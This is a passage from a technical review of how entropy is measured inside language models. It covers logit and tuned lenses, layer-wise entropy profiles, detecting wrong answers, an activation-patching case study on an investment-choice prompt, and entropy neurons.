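For Llama, the fixed opening almost eliminated invalid first tokens. Accuracy rose much less, because the relative probabilities of the labels already contained most of the information. For Phi-4, the most probable first token was still not a label on more than half the questions. Cappelletti and colleagues found that the fixed opening generally improved calibration. Instructing the models to reply with only a label was less reliable and sometimes lowered accuracy.

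*Survey Response Generation* (2025) suggests a fixed opening for simulated surveys too, but there it could hide refusals. The smallest Llama 2 chat model refused to answer about half of the survey questions that Wang and colleagues gave it. A fixed opening would push it towards choosing an option on those questions, and the entropy would describe a choice that the model would not normally have made. Cappelletti and colleagues compared the accuracy of the fixed opening with that of freely written replies. Higher accuracy does not show that the fixed opening preserves a model's usual answers, because two methods can have the same accuracy but disagree on many individual questions.

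## Entropy computed at each layer

A next-token distribution comes from the last layer, so its entropy doesn't show how the model reached it. Suppose a model ends with 98% on "a". Every layer may have ranked "a" highest, or the middle layers may have ranked "b" highest until a late layer moved "a" ahead. To tell these cases apart, researchers estimate a provisional distribution after each layer and compute its entropy.

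### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The vector that reaches the output head is the vector after layer ℓ, written h(ℓ), plus everything that the later layers add to the residual stream. The logit lens leaves out those later additions and applies the model's final steps to h(ℓ) directly:

logit lens(h) = unembed(normalize(h))

A softmax then gives probabilities. In a model with 36 layers, one pass gives 36 distributions, and the last is the model's actual output.

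These provisional distributions are easy to overinterpret. *PatchLens* (2026) warns that later layers may overwrite a token that leads at layer 10, and that information the model relies on later may not appear among the leading tokens. *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (2026) examined fake-news detectors that had to answer A or B, and found that the top token in the middle layers was often an ordinary word instead of A or B. Entropy over the labels and entropy over the full vocabulary can therefore differ even more inside the network than at the output.

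Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found more serious faults in the logit lens. In two model families, its top token in more than half the layers was often the token the model had just processed rather than a plausible next one. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, it also systematically favoured some tokens. Averaged over many texts, its probabilities differed from the model's final ones by a KL divergence of about 4 to 5 bits (2.8 to 3.5 nats) at most layers. By the same measure, the outputs of a small Pythia model and one 75 times its size differed by only 0.0068 bits.

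Their remedy, the tuned lens, translates each layer's vector before applying the final steps:

tuned lens(h) = logit lens(A × h + b)

Each layer has its own matrix A and vector b. Belrose and colleagues trained them to minimize the KL divergence between the lens's distribution and the model's final one, while leaving the model unchanged. Because the training target is the model's output rather than the right answer, training doesn't push the lens to learn facts that the model doesn't use.

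### Entropy-Lens

*Entropy-Lens* (Ali, Caso and colleagues, 2026) applies the logit lens to every layer and keeps only the entropy of each distribution. These values, one per layer, form the token's entropy profile. Ali, Caso and colleagues interpret a rise in entropy from one layer to the next as adding candidates for the next token, and a fall as removing them.

To test this, they defined the candidates as the smallest set of tokens with at least 60% of the probability. In four Llama and Gemma models, the rank correlation between the change in entropy and the change in the number of candidates was 0.74 to 0.88. They also found that neighbouring layers share many candidates, which would not happen if each layer's candidates were chosen independently of the other layers' candidates.

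Some correlation between entropy and the number of candidates is inevitable, because both come from the same distribution and a more even distribution generally needs more tokens to reach 60%. But entropy can change while the number of candidates stays the same. Suppose one token has 60% and the other 40% is spread evenly over 10,000 tokens. The entropy is 4.36 nats, or 78 effective options. If the next layer moves the whole 40% to a single token, the entropy falls to 0.67 nats, or 1.96 effective options, but there is still one candidate. The overlap between layers is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a lens biased towards the same tokens at every layer would produce overlap too.

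Entropy profiles differ clearly between model families. Across 12 models with up to 9 billion parameters, entropy in GPT models started high and gradually fell, while in Llama models it started low, rose to a long plateau and fell near the last layer. Models of different sizes in the same family had similar profiles once Ali and colleagues rescaled the profiles to the same depth. Llama's low initial entropy is hard to interpret as confidence about the next token, because the first layers have incorporated little context.

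Profiles also differ between tasks. Ali and colleagues asked six models to continue a short story, count its words, or identify its main idea or subject. A simple classifier, which labels each profile by the most similar profiles it has seen, identified the task with a ranking score, or AUC, of 95% to 98%, where guessing scores 50%. In a variant of the test with one Gemma model, the last layer's entropy alone gave 77% and the full profile 90%, so the intermediate layers contained information that the output entropy lacked. But the three tasks also lead to different kinds of text, so a classifier could separate them even if the profiles don't track candidates.

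A more direct test is to remove layers. Ali and colleagues ran six models on the multiple-choice test MMLU and, for each question, found the layers with the largest rises and falls in entropy. They then skipped some of these layers by setting their additions to the residual stream to zero. In the Llama models, skipping only the layer with the largest rise reduced accuracy to chance. In three of the four Gemma models, skipping layers where entropy rose also reduced accuracy more than skipping layers where it fell. The opposite was true of the fourth, Gemma2-2B-it. Its base version followed the usual pattern, so instruction training may have caused the reversal, but Ali and colleagues leave the question open.

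The test shows that these layers matter, but not that adding candidates is the reason. A Llama profile starts low and then climbs, so its largest rise may well be in an early layer, and removing an early layer changes the input to every layer after it. Ali and colleagues compared their results with those from skipping random layers, which doesn't control for depth. Skipping other layers at similar depths would be a better comparison.

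### Entropy profiles at different orders

Ali and colleagues also tested whether Shannon entropy was the right choice. They asked two models for poems, scientific pieces and chat logs, and trained the classifier to recognise the format from entropy profiles of different Rényi orders. The AUC was 97% to 98% at order 0.5, 98% to 99% at order 1 (Shannon entropy) and 97% to 98% at order 5. These differences were within the margin of error.

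At more extreme orders, the profiles lost information. Below an order of about 0.2, profiles from different texts were almost identical, and above about 20 they became very similar again. The formula for Rényi entropy, ln(Σ p^q) / (1 − q), explains much of this. The table applies it to three invented layers of a model with a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, and gives the entropies in nats:

| Distribution at the layer | Order 0.1 | Order 1 | Order 20 |
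|---|---|---|---|
| 99% on one token, 1% spread over the rest | 11.0 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| 49.5% on each of two tokens, 1% spread over the rest | 11.0 | 0.86 | 0.70 |
| 50% on one token, 50% spread over the rest | 11.4 | 6.45 | 0.73 |

When q is close to 0, the sum is close to the vocabulary size, D0, so the entropy is close to its maximum of 11.5 nats at every layer. It therefore barely distinguishes a layer that is almost certain of one token from a layer that is split between two.

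Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues' bound puts the entropy at order 20 within about 5% of the leading token's surprisal, so the profile shows little more than the top probability. The last two rows of the table are therefore nearly equal at order 20, even though the leading token has a single strong rival in one row and none in the other.

The similarity between different texts' profiles at high orders is an additional, empirical finding. It doesn't follow from the formula, because the top probability could follow a different path through the layers in each text. The same bound also puts order 5 within 25% of the leading token's surprisal, yet the classifier recognised formats about as well with order 5 as with order 1. It may therefore have needed little more than the top probability at each layer. This makes the result robust to the choice of order, but weakens the case that the profiles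 are useful because they count candidates.

### Definitions of a settled choice

An entropy profile can suggest when a model settles on a token, but researchers define settling in different ways. *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (Hu, 2026) defines the settling layer as the earliest layer from which the leading token stays the same through the final layer. Belrose and colleagues call nearly the same quantity prediction depth.

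Another definition uses an entropy threshold. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (Meng, Xie and Chen, 2026) defines the collapse depth as the first layer whose entropy is 0.25 nats or less, checking every fourth layer of a 28-layer model and using the last one if none qualifies. An entropy of 0.25 nats is 1.28 effective options, so some token must have at least 78% of the probability, though a different token may lead at later layers.

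The two definitions can put the same two prompts in opposite orders. Suppose a 32-layer model has to choose between "a" and "b", and a researcher checks four of its layers:

| Layer | Prompt 1: probability of "a" | Prompt 1: entropy (nats) | Prompt 2: probability of "a" | Prompt 2: entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.30 | 0.61 |
| 16 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| 24 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
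| 32 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.97 | 0.13 |

Prompt 1 settles at layer 16 and prompt 2 at layer 24 when settling is judged by the leading token. Prompt 2 settles at layer 16 when it is judged by the entropy threshold, and prompt 1 never does, so its value is set to 32. The threshold therefore counts prompt 2 as settled at a layer where the lens strongly favours "b", which is not the model's final answer.

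One solution is to require both a clear lead and no later change, as Zhang and colleagues did along the tokens of an answer. With their minimum logit gap of 2, prompt 2 would settle at layer 32, because its gap at layer 24 is only 1.39. Prompt 1 would remain unsettled, which reasonably describes its final split of 70% to 30%.

Hu found that the definitions gave different results in real models. Across six open models with 7 to 21 billion parameters, entropy rose and then fell with depth, as in Entropy-Lens. It fell in the middle layers, but most tokens settled later, and in five of the six models more than half settled in the last quarter of the layers. That share was lowest in Llama-3.1-8B (33%), the only base model, and highest in gpt-oss-20B (85%). A distribution can therefore narrow to a few tokens well before the final top token takes the lead for good.

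Hu computed entropy over only the 256 most probable tokens, so the values can't exceed about 5.5 nats. This cutoff hides any narrowing from thousands of candidates to hundreds in the early layers. It could also change the height of the peak and the layer where it occurs, but it doesn't affect which token is most probable.

### Right and wrong answers

Ali and colleagues tested whether entropy profiles can separate a model's right answers from its wrong ones, which would let researchers flag wrong answers before anyone relied on them. They ran a Llama and a Gemma model on MMLU with three wordings of the prompt. Their classifier's AUC was 67% to 74%, well above guessing but far below its scores for tasks and formats, so it would miss many wrong answers.

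They did not report how well the final layer's entropy would have done alone in this test. Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *LLM Microscope*, with six models on MMLU and a set of trivia questions. They trained classifiers on several features of each layer's provisional distribution, including its entropy and the rank of the token the model eventually produced. Final-layer entropy was among the most important features on the trivia questions, but for every model, a classifier using only the earlier layers did better than one using only the final layer. The earlier layers supplied many more features, which may account for some of the advantage.

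Studies disagree on whether late settling is a good or a bad sign. *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* (2025) used the tuned lens and found that models tended to commit to wrong answers at later layers than right ones. Almost all the correlations (97%) were positive, but 80% of them were below 0.3. Meng and colleagues found the opposite on mathematics problems. When they sorted sampled solutions by average collapse depth, the share of correct ones rose from 17% in the group that collapsed earliest to 41% in the group that collapsed latest.

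The findings may not conflict, because the two studies measured different things. The 2025 study recorded when the model committed to an answer, while Meng and colleagues averaged a threshold-based entropy measure over every token of a long solution, and most of those tokens are not decision tokens. More varied wording could therefore make a solution's average later, regardless of its answer. Collapse depth was also a weak signal for individual solutions, with an AUC of about 60%, but a sampler that used both collapse depth and the probability of the whole solution was more accurate than one that used probability alone. This held in all 12 combinations of model and test, typically by about 4 percentage points.

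### Attention and feed-forward outputs

The residual stream is a sum, so its entropy can hide opposite effects from the parts of a layer. Suppose attention adds a logit gap of 4 in favour of "a" and the feed-forward network adds a gap of 4 in favour of "b". Ignoring normalization and the earlier contents of the stream, each output alone gives 1.09 effective options, but the two gaps cancel, so their sum gives 2. Two outputs that favour neither option would also give 2.

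In *TriLens*, Yang, Gong and colleagues (2026) apply the logit lens to three vectors at each layer: the attention output, the feed-forward output and the residual stream. They record the entropy of each resulting distribution, which gives 84 numbers for a model with 28 layers, and train a small neural network on these numbers to detect false or unsupported answers.

Across three models and four sets of questions, the detector's AUC ranged from 81% to 94%. It beat the strongest earlier detector tested in all 12 combinations, by an average of 12 percentage points. With a simpler linear classifier, the average AUC was 81% using the residual-stream entropy alone and 88% using all three entropies. Using three copies of the residual-stream entropy brought almost no improvement, so the gain came from the separate measurements rather than the number of inputs.

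Conflict between attention and the feed-forward network is probably not the main explanation. When Yang and colleagues added a direct measure of the disagreement between the two distributions, the AUC rose by at most 0.6 points. The entropy of the lens's distribution for one output shows how strongly that output favours particular tokens when the researcher converts it to logits. Yang and colleagues point out that this distribution is not a next-token prediction, since the model never uses the output by itself.

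Yang and colleagues obtained these high scores with a detector trained on labelled examples, and they ran each model over finished answers rather than testing it as it was about to choose. When they trained the detector on one set of questions and tested it on another, the average AUC was 85%. The most informative depth varied with the model and the questions, so a researcher could not always look for errors at the same layer.

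### Unreadable or undecided

The main objection to all these profiles is that an early layer may not represent information in a form the output head can decode. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the early residual stream may hold information, such as word positions, in directions that the unembedding matrix does not use. The logit lens then often gives gibberish or a high entropy. High entropy in an early layer may therefore reflect the lens's failure to decode that layer rather than the model's uncertainty.

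A model with two-number vectors shows how this could happen. Suppose the logit gap between "a" and "b" is twice the vector's first number, and the second number has no effect on the output. An early layer encodes the choice of "a" as (0, 5), so the logit lens gives a gap of 0 and an effective number of 2. A later layer moves the 5 to the first position, which makes the gap 10 and the effective number almost exactly 1. The profile places the choice at the later layer, although that layer only changed how an existing choice was encoded.

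*The Illusion of Superposition?* (2026) may provide a real example of entropy differing without a difference in certainty. It studied a GPT-2 model that can reason in vectors as well as in words. When the model reasoned in words, entropy was high in the early layers and fell by layer 8 or 9 of 12, but when it reasoned in vectors, entropy was low at every layer. The method feeds the model's last-layer vector back in as the next input, so the early layers start with something the output head can already decode, which could explain the low entropy. But a two-layer model trained from scratch had higher entropy when it reasoned in vectors, so the format of the input can't be the whole explanation.

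The tuned lens partly addresses this objection. In the two-number model, it could learn to swap the numbers and would then give the gap of 10 at the early layer. Belrose and colleagues tested whether the tuned lens relies on the same information as the model. They erased one direction at a time from the vectors at a layer of Pythia 410M and measured the effect on the lens's output and on the model's. The two effects had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction had a large effect on the lens but a small one on the model.

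A high entropy remains ambiguous even with the tuned lens, because the model may not have made its choice yet, or it may have stored the choice in a form that a single matrix can't extract. The lens is trained to forecast the final distribution as well as it can. Suppose that half of all prompts end with 98% on "a" and 2% on "b", the other half end with the reverse, and no matrix A can separate the two groups at some layer. The best forecast at that layer is an even split, with an effective number of 2, although the final distribution for every prompt has an effective number of 1.10.

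Another reply is that a profile can be useful whatever its entropies mean. Liu and colleagues used both lenses on three of their models, and the resulting profiles distinguished right from wrong answers about equally well, with AUCs within 3 points of each other. This justifies using the profiles to detect errors, but not describing a rise in entropy as a model considering more options.

Interventions give the most convincing reply because they don't depend on a lens. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) began by using the tuned lens to trace how Pythia-6.9B answers MMLU questions. In the first layers, the top-ranked tokens were mostly very common ones, and later layers replaced most of them. The four option letters usually reached the top ranks within the first half of the network. The highest-ranked letter then kept changing, with some bias towards "A" in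 the middle layers.

In an activation patching experiment, they then ran the model on a different task, labeling a text "positive" or "negative", and copied the vector at the answer position into the same layer of an MMLU run. The model still answered with a letter from A to D when the vector came from an early layer, but it answered "positive" or "negative" to the MMLU question when the vector came from a later layer. The switch happened at about the layer where the tuned lens, on average, first showed the valid options in the top ranks.

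This answers the objection only for information about the set of options. If the early vector at the answer position had already fixed that set, in any format, copying it would have brought "positive" and "negative" with it. The experiment doesn't show at which layer the model chooses among A, B, C and D, because the two runs had different options. Finding that layer would require copying vectors between two runs with the same options but different final choices.

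## Entropy when an intervention reverses a choice

Rios-Sialer and colleagues studied where a choice forms inside the network using two of their investment prompts that offer the same options but lead to different choices. They copied vectors from one prompt's run into the other's and measured the entropy at the decision token after each copy. Entropy peaked at about the layers where the choice reversed. They took this peak as a sign of "genuine uncertainty" that the model has to pass through before reaching its new answer.

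### Two prompts that differ by a deadline

Both prompts offer a choice between a) 20,000 dollars in 6 months and b) 500,000 dollars in 10 years. One also includes a one-sentence, 24-token request for the option with the greatest benefit within 8 months. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 chooses "a", the only option that pays out within that time, when the prompt includes this request, and "b" when it doesn't.

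The options are in the same order in both prompts, so order can't explain why the choice changes. The order may still have contributed to the choice of "a", because this model nearly always took the first option when the deadline was a year.

### Activation patching

*PatchLens* describes activation patching as a process with three runs. The first two process the two prompts normally. The third repeats one of them, but the researcher replaces the model's vector at one layer and position with the one from the other prompt, then lets the remaining layers run as usual. If the output shifts towards the other prompt's answer, the copied vector contained enough information to cause that shift. The entropy after a patch describes the model's real output, whereas the layer-by-layer profiles from the logit lens describe provisional distributions.

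Rios-Sialer and colleagues patched in both directions. To restore the choice of "a", they ran the prompt without the deadline and inserted a vector from the prompt with it. To disrupt that choice, they ran the prompt with the deadline and inserted a vector from the prompt without it. Write y for the logit of "a" minus the logit of "b". The two effects are then

recovery = (y after the patch − y without the deadline) / (y with the deadline − y without it)

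disruption = (y with the deadline − y after the patch) / (y with the deadline − y without it)

Both are 0 if the patch has no effect and 1 if it moves the logit gap all the way to the other prompt's value.

The patch replaced the residual stream vector at only one position, the last token before the choice. Replacing it in an early layer changes almost nothing, because the vector contains little information about the deadline there and later attention layers still read the prompt's own text. After the last layer, the vector alone determines the next-token distribution, so replacing it reproduces the other prompt's output exactly, and the choice has to reverse somewhere between these two points.

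### Entropy after each patch

In the restoring direction, patches before layer 20 left the entropy at about 0.05 nats, with "b" almost certain. Recovery rose from about 0.1 at layer 20 to 1.0 at layer 24, and the entropy peaked between those layers. With later patches it was about 0.2 nats, and "a" was the likely choice. The table gives the peaks for different patches:

| Patched vector | Direction | Peak entropy (nats) | Effective options | Layers |
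|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream entering the layer | Restoring | 1.4 | 4.1 | 22–23 |
| Residual stream leaving the layer | Restoring | 1.1 | 3.0 | 22 |
| Attention output | Restoring | 0.8 | 2.2 | 24–25 |
| Residual stream entering the layer | Disrupting | 0.7 | 2.0 | 24–26 |

The final entropy of 0.2 nats is probably close to the normal entropy for the prompt with the deadline, rather than an after-effect of the patch, because a late patch reproduces that prompt's output. If all the probability is on the two labels, the model gives "b" a probability of about 99% without the deadline and "a" about 95% with it.

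The first two rows of the table are inconsistent. The vector that leaves layer 22 is the same vector that enters layer 23, so the two series of patches should have peaks of the same height, one layer apart. Another appendix has the reversal starting earlier, with recovery of about 0.5 at layer 19. The exact heights and layers are therefore uncertain, but both restoring peaks for the residual stream are well above the disrupting one.

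### A tie between two options

Suppose that "a" and "b" share all the probability, and that it shifts smoothly until the less likely option becomes the more likely one. At some point each option must have a probability of 50%, where the entropy reaches its maximum for two options, ln 2 or 0.69 nats. Any smooth reversal between two options therefore produces a peak of 0.69 nats, whatever causes it.

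That accounts for the disrupting peak of about 0.7 nats. The peak's width also suggests that the reversal was spread over several layers, since the entropy was near 0.7 at layers 24 to 26. Patching proceeds one layer at a time, so a sudden reversal could have skipped the tie. If the logit gap had gone from 4 in favour of "a" to 4 in favour of "b" between two neighbouring layers, the entropy would have been 0.09 nats at both.

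Smaller steps would show the change in the leading option more clearly. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) uses a suitable method, blending the vectors from two prompts in 50 proportions, from all of one to all of the other, and tracking the output for each blend. The change may happen within a narrow range of proportions, because *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) reports that small changes to a model's normal activations tend to have little effect on its output. Blending the two investment prompts' vectors at layer 22 would show whether the entropy reaches its maximum at a tie, and whether that maximum is 0.69 nats or more.

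### Tokens other than "a" and "b"

A tie between two labels can't explain the restoring peak of 1.4 nats. Some probability must have gone to other tokens, and the chain rule for entropy gives the minimum. Let w be the total probability of every token except "a" and "b", and let h(w) be the entropy of "a label or something else". Then

H = h(w) + (1 − w) × H(labels) + w × H(other tokens)

The entropy over the labels is at most ln 2. With a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens, the entropy over the other tokens is at most 11.9 nats. So w must be at least about 5% for H to reach 1.4 nats, and at least 2.6% for H to reach the lower peak of 1.1 nats.

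The minimum applies only if the other tokens share their probability as evenly as possible. If fewer tokens share it, they need more of it in total. Each row of this table has an entropy of about 1.4 nats:

| Number of other tokens, equally likely | "a" and "b" | All other tokens | D1 | D2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% each | 50% | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 42% each | 16% | 4.1 | 2.8 |
| 100 | 45% each | 10% | 4.1 | 2.5 |
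| 150,000 | 48% each | 5% | 4.1 | 2.2 |

The model has four equally strong candidates in the first row, and two plus a long tail of very unlikely tokens in the last. Rios-Sialer and colleagues define the family of Hill numbers but report only D1, which can't distinguish these cases. D2 would have separated them clearly.

The full distribution would settle the matter, and computing it takes only one pass through an open model. It would show the total probability of the two labels and which tokens have the rest. Some of these tokens might be other ways to write the same answer, such as a capital "A" or a label with a space before it. Another might be an opening angle bracket, because the prompt's response template puts the options in angle brackets. In either case, much of the extra entropy would come from uncertainty about format. If the other tokens were unrelated words, it would be more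 likely that the patch had partly broken the computation.

Other experiments confirm that a patch doesn't simply transfer probability from one answer to another. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) describes patches that push models from an outdated answer towards a newer one. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the average log-probability per token rose by 0.880 nats for the newer answer and by 0.263 nats for the outdated one. In three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the outdated answer lost probability, as one would expect if the patch moved probability from it to the newer answer. This difference isn't visible in the logit gap between the two answers, because the gap doesn't depend on their combined probability.

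### Inverse perplexity

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also track the "inverse perplexity" (1 divided by the perplexity) of a short-term response and a long-term one. This is the geometric mean of the probabilities of a response's tokens. They write it as exp(−H), but H here is the average surprisal of the tokens in one given response, not an entropy. It doesn't average over the other responses the model could have produced, so it doesn't measure how many alternatives there were. If "a" has a probability of 25%, its surprisal is 1.39 nats whether the other 75% is all on "b" or spread over thousands of tokens.

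In the restoring direction, the inverse perplexity of the short-term response rose from about 0 to about 1 at layers 22 to 24. The starting value is surprisingly low for a whole response. At an entropy of 0.05 nats, any token other than the leading one has a probability of at most about 0.9%. If "a" had that probability and nine other tokens in the response were certain, the inverse perplexity would be 0.62. The researchers therefore probably scored little more than the label, or other tokens in the response were also very unlikely. If they scored only the label, its inverse perplexity is its probability, and adding the values for "a" and "b" at layer 22 would show how much probability was left for other tokens.

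### A sequence of experiments

Each point on the entropy curve comes from a separate run, and the points are ordered by the layer patched. The curve therefore doesn't show a single run in which the model passes through uncertainty before settling on a choice. Patching layer 22 produces a high-entropy output, and that run is then over as far as this choice is concerned. Patching layer 24 produces a low-entropy output, and nothing in the results shows that the model was uncertain earlier in that run.

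The peak can also arise without uncertainty about either prompt. Suppose the logit gap is 4.7 in favour of "b" without the deadline and 2.9 in favour of "a" with it, which would match the entropies of 0.05 and 0.2 nats. The deadline then shifts the gap by 7.6. If the layers before the patch produce 62% of this shift, inserting their output moves the gap by 4.7, to zero. The remaining layers process a prompt without a deadline, so they don't contribute the other 38%. The options tie only because the researcher combined the first part of one computation with the second part of another.

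In this simple account, where each layer adds a fixed amount for each prompt, recovery and disruption would be equal at every layer. For this pair, however, disruption set in one or two layers later than recovery, which shows that what the later layers add depends on the vector they receive. Rios-Sialer and colleagues infer that the choice of "a" is easier to restore than to break, and describe this as consistent with their results for a group of 71 pairs. But in that group, disruption was generally larger than recovery, by up to 0.39 at layers 20 to 23, so the choice was easier to break. One pair is too little evidence for a general claim about which direction is easier.

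### Does the model reach such states unaided?

Neither prompt produces an entropy close to 1.4 nats without a patch. If the model never reaches the patched state in normal use, the peak may reflect the patch more than how the model chooses. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists hidden states outside the model's normal distribution among the main risks of patching. It also warns that a successful patch doesn't prove that the patched information is the only cause of a behaviour.

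Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that several common interventions produce unusual vectors. Some of these are harmless because the unusual part does not affect later layers. Others activate a "hidden pathway", a part of the network that is inactive on normal inputs, so the intervention can produce the expected answer for the wrong reason.

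The paper gives a small example in which one unit in a network computes x1 + x2 − x3 − x4 and outputs 0 if the result is negative. The vector is (1, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 1, 1, 0) for inputs of class A, and (0, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1, 1) for class B. The unit outputs 0 for all four. A researcher then tries to turn B into A by adding the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The first B vector becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the unit outputs 0.5. This output alone makes the network answer A, although the unit plays no part when the network recognises a real A.

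The investment patch is less artificial than steering in one respect, since it copies a complete vector from a real run. Steering adds a chosen vector to the model's activations, and *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) shows that this almost always creates a state that no prompt can produce, though that state may still be close to a natural one. The investment patch is unnatural because it puts a vector that reflects an 8-month deadline at the end of a prompt that has no deadline, and the later attention layers have to use both.

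Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether patches of complete vectors rely on abnormal activity in later layers. After each patch, they reran the model while keeping every later feed-forward neuron they monitored within its range in normal runs with the same answer. If the new answer depended on neurons outside their normal range, this restriction should remove much of its lead. They ran the test on simple grammar tasks with four models, the largest being Qwen2.5-7B. For every complete-vector patch that changed the answer, the restriction reduced the new answer's lead by no more than the typical lead in a normal run.

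This is reassuring about neurons that leave their normal range, but much less so about unusual combinations of neuron values. Liu and Chen planted hidden pathways in the models to find out what their test could detect. The test caught 80% to 94% of the wrong-mechanism successes when the pathway pushed neurons out of range, but at most 2.6% when each neuron stayed in range and only the combination was abnormal. The second case is the relevant one here because the investment patch combines two normal computations. Liu and Chen also counted only patches that changed the answer, while the entropy peak comes from patches about halfway to changing it.

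Measuring how far a patch moves a vector is an easier check. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) compares the change in direction and length with the normal variation between prompts. But distance alone is a weak guide. On one of Liu and Chen's tasks, patches that worked through a planted pathway were closer to normal vectors than patches that worked properly. The confidence study's better argument is that its interventions disturbed two neighbouring positions by similar amounts but had very different effects on the model's stated confidence, which general disruption would not explain.

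Rios-Sialer and colleagues report no comparable control for the entropy peak. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026) describes controls that could be used here. The study patched three small models, including Qwen3-4B, in both directions on 512 questions, and compared the results with those from random changes of equal size and from replacing a vector with itself, which should change nothing. If a random change at layer 22 also raised the investment prompt's entropy to 1.4 nats, the deadline would explain little of the peak.

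An even more direct test would leave out the patch and vary the deadline and the sums of money until the model gave "a" and "b" equal probability. If entropy at these ties was about 0.69 nats, the additional entropy at the restoring peak would probably come from the intervention. If it was about 1.4 nats, the patched state would look much more like one the model reaches without intervention.

### Patches at different positions

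To find which words matter, as well as which layers, Rios-Sialer and colleagues kept the layer fixed and patched different positions in the prompt. In the restoring direction, recovery was highest at positions 130 to 140, where, they say, the model writes its choice. Entropy there peaked at about 0.3 nats. In the disrupting direction, the effect was strongest at positions 95 to 105, in the words that state the 8-month time horizon, and entropy peaked at about 0.5 nats.

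With only two options, 0.3 nats corresponds to a split of about 91% to 9%, and 0.5 nats to 80% to 20%. Neither peak is a tie, and entropy alone doesn't show which label was ahead.

The researchers conclude that the model stores the deadline in one place and reads it in another. That is plausible, and their attention results support it, because patches to attention had almost no effect at the deadline but a clear effect at positions 130 to 140. But the difference between the two directions may come partly from how they aligned the prompts. The shorter prompt has no deadline, so their method matches the deadline's positions with part of the next instruction, which is to select an option. A disrupting patch therefore replaces the deadline with information from another sentence, while a restoring patch has no natural position for the deadline's vectors.

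The position numbers are also ambiguous. Positions 130 to 140 are near the end of the 142-token prompt but at least 26 tokens from the end of the 166-token one. The words "I choose:" appear in both the response template and the reply, so a position number could refer to either occurrence if the prompt isn't specified.

### Results for groups of pairs

Pairs in which both prompts have a deadline avoid most of this mismatch. Of the 71 pairs in the group, 57 had a different deadline in each prompt, 10 had no deadlines, and 4 had a deadline in just one prompt, like the pair in the case study. Rios-Sialer and colleagues analysed the first two kinds separately.

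With the feed-forward outputs restored, average entropy peaked at about 1.4 nats for the 57 pairs with deadlines and 0.30 nats for the 10 without, or about 4.1 and 1.3 effective options. The high value shows that the result for the single pair was not a fluke. Two labels alone can give at most 0.69 nats, so at least some of the pairs with deadlines must have put probability on other tokens.

The low entropy in the pairs without deadlines may only mean that feed-forward outputs had little influence on the choice. Disrupting these outputs almost eliminated the short-term response in the pairs with deadlines but hardly affected it in the others. A patch that barely changes the choice shouldn't be expected to produce a tie, so the low entropy doesn't show that the model was more certain when there was no deadline. Disrupting attention had a larger effect in the pairs without deadlines, with a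 narrow peak at layers 21 and 22.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues argue that the restoring patch in the case study moves the model from its behaviour without a deadline to its behaviour with one. They cite the matching entropy peaks of 1.4 nats, which they say are not a coincidence. But the peak for the 57 pairs came from feed-forward outputs at layer 20, while the case study's came from the residual stream at layers 22 and 23. Many distributions have an entropy of 1.4 nats, so the match is weak evidence that the two patches do the same thing. Comparing the leading tokens at the two peaks would be a better test.

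### A preference before the decision token

The choice may have formed before the position the researchers patched in the case study. They recorded the model's vectors for 4,588 investment prompts and used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the vectors vary most. They checked whether prompts that led to short-term and long-term choices formed separate groups.

The change appeared at the boundary between the user's message and the model's reply. This boundary has four tokens: a marker that ends the user's turn, a line break, a marker that opens the next turn and the word "assistant". At the first marker, the vectors were in order of deadline, from seconds to centuries, but the two kinds of choice overlapped. By "assistant", the choices formed two clearly separate groups. This separation came before the model wrote "I choose:" and reached the decision token, which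 agrees with the finding of Zhang and colleagues that a preference can become readable well before the answer.

Separate groups don't prove that the model has decided. At the line break after "assistant", the two choices were already separable at layer 0, the first layer. The model can hardly have compared the investments by then. More likely, the separation reflected some feature of the prompt that tends to go with one choice, such as a short deadline. The researchers call these plots descriptive and did not test the separation statistically.

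The late layers give better evidence because the plots and the patches agree there. At the last token before the choice, the two groups began to separate at about layer 21 and were fully separate by layer 24, where patches to the same position reversed the choice. But those patches show only that the vector at that position can determine the answer. The model may have made the choice there, or it may have copied a preference from the turn boundary. Patching the vector at "assistant" without patching the later positions would help distinguish these possibilities. If that reversed the answer, the preference at the boundary would be a cause of the choice.

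## Neurons that change entropy with little effect on the leading token

The patches to the investment prompts changed the entropy and reversed the model's choice, but entropy can also change while the leading token stays the same. Some neurons in a model's last layer flatten the whole next-token distribution without favouring any particular token, so a rise in the effective number of options doesn't always mean there is new support for a rival option.

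### How an entropy neuron works

A neuron here is one unit of a feed-forward network. It computes a single number, its activation, multiplies a fixed vector of output weights by that number, and adds the result to the residual stream. The final normalization then divides the residual stream vector by a measure of its size before the unembedding matrix produces the logits.

In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) explain how "entropy neurons" act through this division. Such a neuron has large output weights that point mostly in directions the unembedding matrix maps close to zero, so its output barely changes any logit directly. But the output makes the vector longer, so the normalization divides everything by a larger number, and all the logits shrink together, as they would at a higher temperature.

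Suppose a model has three tokens and a vector of four numbers. The normalization divides the vector by its root mean square (the square root of the average of the squared numbers). The output head then multiplies the first three numbers by 2.5 to get the logits of "a", "b" and "c", and ignores the fourth.

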